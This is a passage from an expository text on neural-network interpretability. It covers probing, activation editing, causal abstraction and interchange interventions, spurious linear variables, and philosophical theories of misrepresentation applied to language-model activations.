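A researcher can also change a concept's value, rather than remove it, and check whether the output changes to match. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello. In Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's pieces, so the legal moves depend on the colours of the pieces already on the board. The network's training data contained only moves, not board positions, but it learned to predict legal moves accurately.

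*Emergent World Representations* (2022) used non-linear probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations. It then edited those activations to correspond to a different board, for example by turning a black piece on one square white, and the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that simple vector arithmetic was enough to make such edits, using directions for whose piece was on each square instead of the piece's colour. Later work on the network, such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), describes it as first updating its model of the board and then using that model to predict legal moves.

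This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which many kinds of damage could cause. If a piece changes colour, the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves become legal or illegal, and random damage would be unlikely to produce those changes in the network's predictions. The method is harder to apply to language models, because few concepts have such exact consequences for the next word. Othello-GPT is an especially favourable case, since the legal moves depend entirely on the board and whose turn it is.

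### Recent cases in language models

When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, some language models recommend walking and overlook that the car has to be there. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied 100 scenarios with a similar hidden requirement. Each scenario had one version in which the requirement applied, one in which it didn't, and one that stated it outright. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt distinguished the first two versions with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B.

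Li and colleagues then reran the first version, but replaced the last token's activation at the probe's best layer with the activation from the version that stated the requirement. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log odds of the correct answer over the tempting one by 6.4, multiplying the odds by about 590. In GPT-OSS-20B, the log odds barely changed (−0.07). When the requirement didn't apply, the same replacement had little effect on either model (−0.84 and +0.03), so in Qwen3-14B it did not simply push every answer towards driving.

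Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B encodes the requirement but its decision doesn't depend on it. The paper's title overstates this. GPT-OSS-20B answered correctly 76.5% of the time when the requirement applied and 86.8% when it didn't. Since the right answer differs between the two versions, a model that ignored the requirement could not have done well on both. The requirement must affect the answer somehow, perhaps through other token positions or several layers at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations at more than one layer might have changed the answer. Their result supports the narrower claim that the probe succeeded on an activation that did not control the answer.

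An edit can also fail because the probe found the wrong direction. Emneby and colleagues showed this in Llama-2-7B using the birth years of 8,000 people, for which earlier work had already found a direction that affects the model's answers. In the activation for one person, they replaced the component along the probe's direction with the component for another person, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as without an edit. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, reduced the error to 7.1, although it fitted the birth years less closely.

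They explain the difference by looking at the weight that a probe gives to each principal component of the activations:

weight = covariance with Z / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, and λ sets the size of the penalty, which is 0 for ordinary least squares. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the concept, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the component that hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.01. An edit along the unpenalized probe's direction changes little that the network responds to, even if the network uses the concept. Until the researcher has tried better directions, a failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

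A probe may also mix directions that matter to the network with directions that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer incorrectly. They broke the activations into simpler components and ranked these in two ways, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing components that ranked highly in both changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

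Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared components partly for their influence on the answer, so the large effect is not surprising. The result for the probe-only components is more informative, because removing them shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did, but changed fewer answers. On statements the researchers had not used to rank the components, removing the probe-only ones still changed 8.5% of answers, compared with 12.2% for the shared ones and 1% for random ones.

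A network's use of a concept may also change during training while a probe's accuracy stays the same. Wang and colleagues measured what share of the next-word loss's sensitivity to small changes in h came from changes along a concept's directions, compared with directions from a control task. For part of speech at layer 3 of Pythia-1B, this measure peaked early in training and then fell, although part of speech remained easy to decode.

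### Harding's definition of use

Harding offers a general definition that these experiments approximate. It starts from the problem that we don't know how the later layers decode information about Z. Harding therefore considers every probe that both predicts Z successfully and is a plausible stand-in for those layers. Researchers might, for example, count only linear probes, and only the smallest that do the job. An edit a, which turns h into a(h), has to meet two conditions:

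- It makes every such probe g less certain about Z, so the entropy of g's prediction from a(h) is higher than from h.
- It leaves the predictions of plausible probes for every other property Y approximately unchanged.

The network uses the information about Z on a given input if an edit makes the probe less certain about Z and makes the output worse "in an expected way". If a probe gave "plural" a probability of 0.95 before the edit and 0.6 after it, the entropy of its prediction rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits, which meets the first condition.

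The phrase about expected effects excludes damage unrelated to Z. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit to number makes these 50% each, the model was using number. If the edit instead produces 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse, but the model still gets the number right. Harding would take this to suggest that the edit had disturbed another property, in this case tense.

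That response is reasonable, but a researcher who dismisses every surprising result as a faulty edit will never find that a network doesn't use Z. To avoid this, researchers should say in advance which outputs they expect the edit to change, and use separate probes to check how it affects other properties.

The definition also seems too narrow in requiring the output to get worse. Harding imagines that GPT-3, given the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", resolves "she" to the patient because it represents doctors as male. If the doctor was the one who was unwell, removing the gender information might improve the answer, even though the model had been using it. A better test for cases like this would be whether the output *changes* in an expected way. Harding requires a worse output because the definition concerns information that helps the network perform its task.

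### Objections to testing use by editing

The requirement to leave every other property unchanged is very hard to meet. In the toy network, suppose the first entry of h also indicates whether the subject is alive. Removing the number direction changes that entry from 3 to 0.6, so a later layer may make mistakes about living things. A drop in performance would then not show that the network used number. Harding argues that iterative projection does not prevent this problem, because it removes all linearly readable information about Z even when a smaller change would be enough.

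Researchers can limit the problem by testing on inputs where number and being alive vary independently, or by choosing an edit that changes the number probe's output as much as possible and the other probe's output as little as possible. Elazar and colleagues' control, which gives the labels back, is less helpful when the two properties are correlated, because the retrained layer can use the restored number labels to guess which subjects are alive. Its recovery then doesn't prove that the projection removed only number.

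Some properties are impossible to separate even in principle. Let Y be "the subject is plural and alive". An edit that makes it uncertain whether a living subject is plural also makes Y uncertain, so no edit can satisfy the second condition for Y. Taken literally, the definition then implies that no network ever uses number. Harding accepts that researchers have to choose a limited set of properties to hold fixed, based on which ones could plausibly explain the network's behaviour. They can leave out compounds like Y and hold "alive" fixed instead. A more general fix would require only that the edit leave the probability of Y unchanged *given* Z. Harding also accepts that where two correlated properties can't be separated, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

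The definition can also miss real use. Suppose a later layer reads the subject's number from the activation at the verb, but if that activation doesn't provide it, a layer after that reads it from the noun. Removing number at the verb then doesn't change the output, so the definition wrongly implies that the network didn't use it there. Counterfactual accounts of information have the same problem with the angel who would have set the thermometer. Harding suggests checking how the edit changes the prediction at each following layer, which researchers can estimate by applying the network's output layer to that layer's activations. If the prediction gets worse and then recovers, the network was using the information and had a backup. Researchers can also remove the concept from all the relevant positions at once, although larger edits do more damage.

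Edited activations may also be unlike any that the network normally produces. In the toy network, plural sentences score 3 and singular ones score −1 or −2, so a score of 0 might never occur without an edit. The later layers were not trained on such activations and may respond strangely, especially if many layers come after the edit. Removing random directions only partly controls for this, since a random edit of the same size may not be equally unusual.

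Swapping in a value from another real input, as Emneby and colleagues did with birth years, is better because the new value occurs naturally, though not necessarily together with the rest of the activation. Researchers can also check that the network still functions. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared components, the activations lost only 5.7% of their length on average, and the model still answered every question with "True" or "False". The Othello experiments give the most direct evidence that the network still functions, because a malfunctioning network would be unlikely to pick out the legal moves for the altered board.

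Finally, the conclusion depends on which probes are plausible stand-ins for the later layers. Iterative projection removes only what linear probes can read, and Harding notes that non-linear probes could still recover Z afterwards. If the later layers decode Z non-linearly, they may keep using it after the projection, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the network did not use it. This matters much more for an edit in the middle of a deep network than for Elazar and colleagues' result on phrase boundaries, where only the word-prediction layer followed the edited activations.

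### Steering without information

A direction can carry no information about Z even if pushing activations along it makes a network behave as though Z were true. Suppose the second entry of h is 0 for every ordinary input, but a positive value would cause a later layer to favor plural verbs. Setting the entry to 1 makes the network write "are" after any subject. Yet the entry carries 0 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural, because it never varies without the edit.

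Chalmers discusses causal tracing, a method that relies almost entirely on how the network uses its activations. Researchers gave the language model GPT-J the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the answer changed, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Some activations in a middle layer were especially important. By altering that layer, the researchers could make the model say that the tower was in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it.

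This is evidence that the layer helps the model answer questions about the tower. But the tower is always in Paris, so the entropy of its location is 0 bits, and no activation can have mutual information with it. The result is also limited evidence of a stored belief because, according to Chalmers, the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower".

A direction that steers behaviour may also carry information about something other than Z. Near the output, pushing h in a direction that favours "are" makes the verb plural, but ordinarily that direction may indicate the next word rather than whether the subject is singular or plural. Similarly, the shared components that Tiwari and colleagues take to carry information about truth might instead reflect a tendency to answer "True" whatever the facts. In a test on 800 statements, removing these components changed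 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", without making the model more accurate.

To find out what information a steering direction carries, researchers have to measure how unedited activations vary along it. Emneby and colleagues did this for birth years. They used a form of subspace patching to train one direction purely for its effect on the predicted decade, and it steered the model better than either probe. In unedited activations, it accounted for about 31% of the variance in birth year, compared with 75% for the ridge probe, so it carried some information about birth year but much less than a probe could extract.

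## Encoding as a role in a causal model

Some directions carry information that the network ignores, and others steer the network without carrying information about the concept. Researchers who use *causal abstraction* have a definition of encoding that should exclude both. They write a simple procedure for the task, with the concept as one of its variables. The activations encode the concept if the input determines them as it determines that variable, and if changing them affects the output as changing the variable would.

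### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then add the third. Written as a *high-level model*, a small causal model with named variables, this procedure is

S = x + y

output = S + z

An *alignment map* specifies which activations correspond to which variable. Suppose the hypothesis is that the activation at some location L encodes the partial sum S. The researcher tests it with an *interchange intervention*:

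1. Run the network on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and store the activation at L.
2. Run it on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at L with the stored one.
3. Compare the output with what the high-level model gives after the same swap.

Without a swap, the answer is 6. In the high-level model, the swap changes S to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves z at 3, so the output should be 12. If the network outputs 6 instead, the swap had no effect. If it outputs 15, L probably holds the total of all three numbers.

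A probe might read z from the activation at L, because L can receive input from all three numbers. But if the network outputs 12, it has used the 3 from the base input and not the 6 from the source, so L does not encode z in the causal sense.

One correct swap is weak evidence that L holds x + y, because the output would also be 12 if L held y + z (11 + 1) or x + z (10 + 2). A source of (2, 4, 8) separates the three hypotheses, since the output should be 9 if L holds x + y, 13 if it holds y + z, and 12 if it holds x + z. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares rival causal models of this kind in a small GPT-2 model trained to add three numbers.

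The 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs of base and source. If the network matches the high-level model on every pair, and on the corresponding swaps for z, it implements that model exactly. Real networks rarely do, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. This score needs a baseline, as a probe's accuracy does. A location with no effect on the output would still score 6.7%, because that is how often two random inputs have the same x + y.

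Even a perfect score doesn't settle whether L stores the sum, because every swap would also give the right output if L stored 4 and 5 separately and a later layer added them.

### Learning the alignment map

Early studies matched each variable to its own group of neurons, but a network may spread a variable over neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a toy network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs are 1. It computes

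h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose h₁ encodes x₁. Swapping h₁ from the input (1, 1) into the input (0, 1) should then change the answer to "true". But the new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

The problem is the choice of axes, because this network rotates its inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates h back, swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the result is the normal activation for (1, 1), and the network outputs "true".

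Geiger, Wu and colleagues' method, *distributed alignment search*, learns the rotation R from examples. It builds the new activation as

h′ = R⁻¹(k coordinates from R·h_source, the rest from R·h_base)

and an optimiser adjusts R until the network's output after a swap matches the high-level model's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns k too.

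One test of the learned-rotation method used a task that has also been given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural high-level model decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a small trained network, the learned rotation reached 100% accuracy on the training swaps, while the best match to groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%. A rival model that stored only the identity of the first object never got above 55%.

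Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the activation stored the relation itself or only its parts. They took the coordinates that encoded whether the first pair matched and searched within them for the identity of the first object. Accuracy was 51%, about chance, so the network seemed to have computed the relation itself. In a BERT model trained on a language task, swaps at layer 9 were 100% accurate for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the coordinates for entailment split into one part for each word, with an accuracy of 97–98%. The activation stored the two words, and later layers computed the relation between them.

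### Dormant pathways

A learned direction can pass the swap test even if the network never uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* In the earlier toy network, the second entry of h is 0 for every ordinary input, but making it positive produces a plural verb. Suppose the first entry is 4 for plural subjects and −4 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it, and the network normally determines the verb in some other way.

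Swapping the first entry has no effect, because nothing reads it. Swapping the second has no effect either, because it is always 0. But a swap can also follow the diagonal between them, v = (1, 1)/√2. For a single direction, the formula is

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

With a plural source (4, 0) and a singular base (−4, 0), h′ is (0, 4). The second entry is now positive, so the network outputs "are". If we judged directions only by the network's outputs, we would accept the diagonal as its direction for number.

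Makelov and colleagues call the unread direction "disconnected" and the unused one "dormant". They found a real case in a task where a language model has to name the person who receives something. Distributed alignment search found a direction in a perceptron layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, but earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Perceptron layers are especially prone to this because their hidden activations typically have about four times as many entries as their output, so around three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method, and they found another direction for the same information that passed further tests of its role in the network.

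The same facts are also consistent with two directions that both carry the concept and normally cancel each other's effects. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible, because nearly every perceptron layer between two communicating parts of a network would have to contain such a pair.

According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied in 2024 that a genuine direction can also lie partly in dimensions that later layers ignore. Suppose h is (2, 2) for plural subjects and (−2, −2) for singular ones, and later layers read only the second entry. Number then varies along the diagonal, even though the first entry has no effect.

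The reply is right that a direction isn't illusory just because later layers don't read one of its components. But in the network with the dormant entry, the component that later layers can read doesn't vary with grammatical number. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the readable component differs between singular and plural sentences in unedited activations. If it does, the swap may be using the network's own pathway; otherwise, the swap has created a new one.

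### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation is a very restricted kind of alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction permits any one-to-one map from activations to new coordinates, including very complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task. The theorem has five assumptions:

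- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output can be reached from some activation.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The addition example shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose a network really adds y and z first, and someone claims that it adds x and y first. Each input has its own activation, so a map can send the activation for (1, 2, 3) to a vector with the partial sum, 3, in one coordinate and a code for the input in the others. Swapping in the partial sum from (4, 5, 6) changes the 3 to 9. No input produces a 9 together with the code for (1, 2, 3), so the map can match this combination with a freely chosen activation. The proof uses one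 from which the network outputs 12.

The map did all the arithmetic, and the network only had to be able to output 12. The argument that activations carry as much information about any concept as the raw text does relies on the same assumption about distinct activations. Tiago Pimentel co-wrote both papers.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one, using reversible neural networks as non-linear maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, accuracy with linear maps fell sharply by the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer stored the two comparisons there. Accuracy with non-linear maps was nearly perfect at every layer, so the conclusion about where the network stores the comparisons depended on the choice of map.

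They also tried untrained networks, which the theorem doesn't cover because these networks can't do the task. On the pairs of objects, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. They then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The high-level model had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned this task, but the non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size.

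The untrained models had no algorithm for these maps to find, so the maps must have learned much of the task themselves, as a powerful probe can. Rotations are less prone to this, but they can do it too. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran their search on random networks, accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

The maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments had two limits. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. For the algorithm that stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were too small.

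### Spurious variables under linear maps

*Parasite Features* shows that allowing only linear maps isn't enough. It begins with a thought experiment in which an ordinary English language model is given one extra neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before. But a diagonal direction between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number makes the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb is "is" or "are".

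Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a variable whenever three conditions hold: one direction separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, another direction steers the output, and the gap between the two groups of inputs is large enough compared with the spread within each. The map turns a difference along the separating direction into a change along the steering direction, stretching it as needed. A similar theorem holds for rotations, which can't stretch, under stricter conditions.

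They found the gender variable in a real model, Pythia-1B. Their high-level model was deliberately absurd, making the verb depend on the subject's gender, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". A rotation alone had a modest effect. When they added a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, swapping in the activation from a sentence about a woman strongly favoured plural verbs on held-out sentences.

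Their other example, unlike that one, is an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to 11, so a 1 carries over to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B stores whether there is a carry, swapping in that variable from 18 + 11, which has none, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had not found the variable with rotations. The slightly more flexible map found one that worked when swapped, but it combined a direction that separates sums with a carry from those without and another that shifts the answer by 10. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that another part of the model might have compensated for the loss, but the result is good evidence that the model doesn't normally add this way.

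This problem extends beyond dormant pathways, because the model may use both directions for other purposes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) concerns swaps that push activations into states the network doesn't normally produce. Looking for such states would expose a dormant pathway but could miss the gender variable, since a swap may produce an activation much like those of ordinary plural sentences.

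Unedited activations are again more informative than edited ones. For genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. In the gender experiment, the activations for sentences about men and women all lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and only the swap moved some of them out.

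### Which maps to allow

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem about unrestricted maps and keep a permissive definition. They argue that if someone only wants to control one fixed network on a fixed set of inputs, any map that gives this control is good enough. But researchers usually want to explain what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, and a good explanation needs a map that also works on those inputs. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the child should also succeed with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. If they fail, we should conclude they were using a narrower procedure.

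The failure on new names supports this proposal because it exposes maps that had fitted particular names. But testing on new inputs doesn't exclude every spurious variable. The gender variable worked on held-out sentences, and it should work on any noun whose gender the model registers in the same way. So researchers also need to check unedited activations and remove the variable, as Sutter and colleagues did for the carry.

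Restricting the maps to linear ones would rule out the worst cases, but the restriction itself needs justification. Some theoretical results derive linear representations from how language models are built and trained, but Lee and colleagues point out that these results apply only to the last layer, where the model computes its output scores directly from weighted sums of the activation. Their survey also lists more papers that assume linear representation to justify a method than papers that test this assumption.

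Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is limited evidence that such models represent concepts linearly, because most researchers had searched only with linear maps. The design of transformers gives some reason to expect linear representations. After rescaling an activation, attention and the perceptron both begin by taking weighted sums of its entries, so they can easily use a concept that has its own direction. But the perceptron then applies a non-linear function, which lets it also respond to concepts arranged in a circle.

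There is also some experimental support. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested in 2025, an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect accuracy before training and throughout it, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally justify inferring from this that the model represents the variable linearly, though they find the inference tempting. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation. In other cases, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has found a principled way to do that for alignment maps or for probes.

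## Getting the concept wrong: misrepresentation and which concept is encoded

A researcher can know that an activation tracks something for a lawlike reason, and that later layers use it, without knowing which concept it encodes. Suppose a probe on a small network gives a positive score to every sentence with a plural subject, but also to sentences with singular subjects that end in "s", such as "news" and "physics". Later layers use the probe's direction to choose the verb, so the network writes "The news from the markets are bad".

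If a positive score means that the subject is plural, as seems natural, then the activation is false for "news", and the network has mistaken the word for a plural. But a positive score could also mean that the subject is plural or ends in "s". In that case the activation is correct, and the later layers make the error by putting "are" after subjects that don't take it.

### The disjunction problem

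On Dretske's definition, signals carry only true information, so the activation for "news" can't carry the false information that the subject is plural. At most it carries the information that the subject is plural or ends in "s". But a representation can be false, like the belief that it is raining when it isn't, so representing something must involve more than carrying information about it.

The simplest causal theory of thought, on which an inner state represents whatever causes it, has the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state usually caused by cats but sometimes by small dogs. The theory doesn't explain why this state means "cat" rather than "cat or small dog". If every cause counts, each apparent mistake adds to what the state represents, so the state can never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

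A thought can be about something other than what caused it, even when nobody makes a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Mick's talk about a childhood dog reminds Scott of a childhood cat.

A probe raises the same problem, because the researcher chooses its label. In the example, a positive score could mean any of these:

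- The subject is plural.
- The subject is plural or ends in "s".
- The subject is "keys", "children", "news" or another word on a long list.

Causal abstraction doesn't help to choose the natural label. Suppose the high-level model's variable is "plural". Swapping in the activation from a sentence whose subject is "news" will make the network produce "are" where the high-level model predicts "is". The high-level model would correctly predict "are" if its variable were "plural or ends in s". A search for the closest match between the network and a high-level model therefore favours labels under which the activations are never wrong.

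There is also the problem of explaining why an activation represents a distant cause rather than a nearer one. When someone sees a dog, light from the dog forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to activity in the brain. That activity represents the dog, even though it correlates at least as well with the image. In a network, an activation at layer 12 likewise depends on the subject's grammatical number only through the tokens and the activations at layer 11. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call solving both problems at once the "hard problem". They examined eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 hybrids, and found that none solved it.

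### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the idea that small dogs cause the "cat" state only because cats do. If cats stopped causing it, small dogs would stop too. But if people got better at recognising small dogs, cats would still cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out the theory as three conditions. A state X means "cat" if

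1. it is a law that cats cause X;
2. anything else that causes X does so only because cats do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds between the laws at a single time, and is not just a matter of history.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so before, but salivation doesn't mean "food".

One objection is that a drug or an electrode could cause almost any brain state, whether or not cats also cause it. Such causes are routine in neural networks, where a researcher can give an activation a positive score by editing it. Another objection is that the theory may be circular. Anyone who says that small dogs cause X because people mistake them for cats has already assumed that X means "cat".

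The theory also fails to settle the case of "news". Suppose the network recognises most plurals by their final "s" and has learned irregular ones such as "children" separately. Removing its response to the "s" stops both "keys" and "news" from getting a positive score, so there is no one-way dependence between the two responses. Retraining the network on a language whose plurals didn't end in "s" might also stop "news" from getting a positive score. That would suggest the response to "news" arose from the response to plurals, but the third condition excludes evidence about how the response arose.

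### Functions, producers and consumers

A broken fuel gauge can be wrong because it still has the function of showing how much fuel there is. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske used this idea to explain how inner states can be wrong. On his account, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because selection or learning recruited it to indicate that thing.

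Dretske saw a difficulty in the magnetic bacteria described earlier. A bar magnet held near a northern bacterium may make it swim up into water with too much oxygen and die. If the function of the bacterium's own magnets is to indicate water with little oxygen, they have misrepresented where that water is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly. Evolution favoured the magnets because they indicated low-oxygen water by indicating the field's direction, so both descriptions of their function fit.

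To avoid this problem, Dretske required that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that there is no fixed list of nearby signals that its state could represent instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list becomes fixed when the creature dies. For a network whose weights no longer change after training, the list becomes fixed as soon as training ends.

Dretske's strict notion of indication, on which a signal indicates a condition only if it guarantees that condition, creates another problem. If the singular noun "news" got a positive score throughout training, a positive score never guaranteed a plural subject, so training can't have recruited the score to indicate one. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory.

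An earlier version of Dretske's theory relied on a learning period, after which mistakes become possible. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which a person stops learning. A learner who mistakes a fox for a dog after the last lesson would have made the same mistake if shown the fox just before it, so perhaps the learner had learned "dog or fox". The theory can't rule this out by appealing to what the teacher intended, because it was supposed to explain meaning without relying on anyone's intentions.

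Networks avoid part of this problem, because a training run has a recorded end and the loss penalises "The news are" regardless of what anyone intends. But the loss applies only to the output word. Training could correct the mistake by giving "news" a negative score, or by leaving the score alone and changing the later layers to treat "news" as an exception. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether the mistake was in the activation or in the later layers.

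Millikan looks instead at the *consumers* of a signal, the systems that respond to it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. Each call represents the circumstances in which the response helps the monkeys survive. The call need not be reliable, provided it was right often enough for the response to benefit the monkeys. In our network, the later layers are the consumers. Predicting "are" when the score was positive lowered the loss if the subject was plural, so a positive score means "plural" and is wrong for "news".

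This is the result we wanted, but critics argue that Millikan's account makes content too specific. A frog benefits from snapping at a fly only if the fly carries no infection and no crow is about to eat the frog, so the account seems to imply that the frog represents these conditions too. Similarly, predicting "are" lowered the loss only when the writer of the training text had made the verb agree with its subject, so the score might mean "plural subject, in a text by a careful writer".

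Paul Pietroski raises a different objection, using imaginary creatures called kimu. They climb a hill every morning because they like the sight of red, and this happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. On Millikan's account, their inner state represents the absence of snorf, even if they have never seen one and would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf.

On Karen Neander's theory, what a state represents depends on what its *producer* evolved to respond to. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things and can't detect whether they are nutritious. So on Neander's theory, the frog represents something small, dark and moving, whereas on Millikan's it represents food. The two theories may also give different results for the network. If the earlier layers learned to respond to a final "s", Neander's theory suggests that the score represents a spelling pattern.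 The same training history therefore supports two labels, depending on whether we look at how the network computes the score or how it uses it.

### Shea's account and the task

On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, a correlation counts toward what a state represents if it helps explain how a system performs a *task function*, and if it holds for a single reason rather than by coincidence. Harding describes a task function as a sufficiently robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised.

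Suppose the network's task is to make verbs agree with their subjects. The correlation between a positive score and a plural subject explains why the network usually succeeds. The correlation with "plural or ends in s" explains less, because putting "are" after a subject that fits this description is correct only when the subject is plural. On Shea's account, the score therefore probably represents plurality, even though the disjunctive label predicts the network's output better.

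Yetman objects to tying representation to success. A driver who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but is still using a map. Shea could perhaps reply that someone made the map to help drivers who hold it properly. Whether something counts as a representation would then depend on which task shaped the system, and for a language model that task isn't obvious.

BERT, for example, first learned to predict hidden words and to tell whether one sentence followed another. Researchers can then tune it to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. GPT-3 can learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, and Harding leaves open whether such learning can give a system a function. People also select among whole models, since they soon stop using the less successful ones.

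Whether an activation is wrong may depend on which of these processes we choose. Suppose a model's activations mark "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" as true. If their function is to predict what people write, and people often write this, the activations may be doing what training shaped them to do. If their function comes from later tuning that rewarded accurate answers, they are wrong. Harding cites Mollo and Millière's suggestion that current tuning methods encourage models to perform tasks that involve the world.

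Training text can also contain concepts that apply to nothing. A model trained on medieval medicine might appear to encode whether a patient has too much black bile, although no patient ever did. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, discusses the similar possibility that nothing is really coloured and our experience of colour is wrong in the same way every time. Mendelovici argues that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for such errors. The medical model's activations can't have tracked black bile, so these theories would suggest that the activations encode something else, such as what medieval doctors wrote about patients of a certain kind.

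Harding avoids having to discover a model's function by letting the researcher specify a task and a measure of success. A claim about representation is then relative to that task. Yetman thinks this is too restrictive, because a map of Toronto helps explain journeys between any two points in the city. But limiting the claim to a specified task makes it testable.

### Harding's condition on error

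Harding counts activations as representing Z only if one of them could misrepresent it. Misrepresenting Z differs from not representing it. Activations that carry no information about part of speech, for example, can't misrepresent it.

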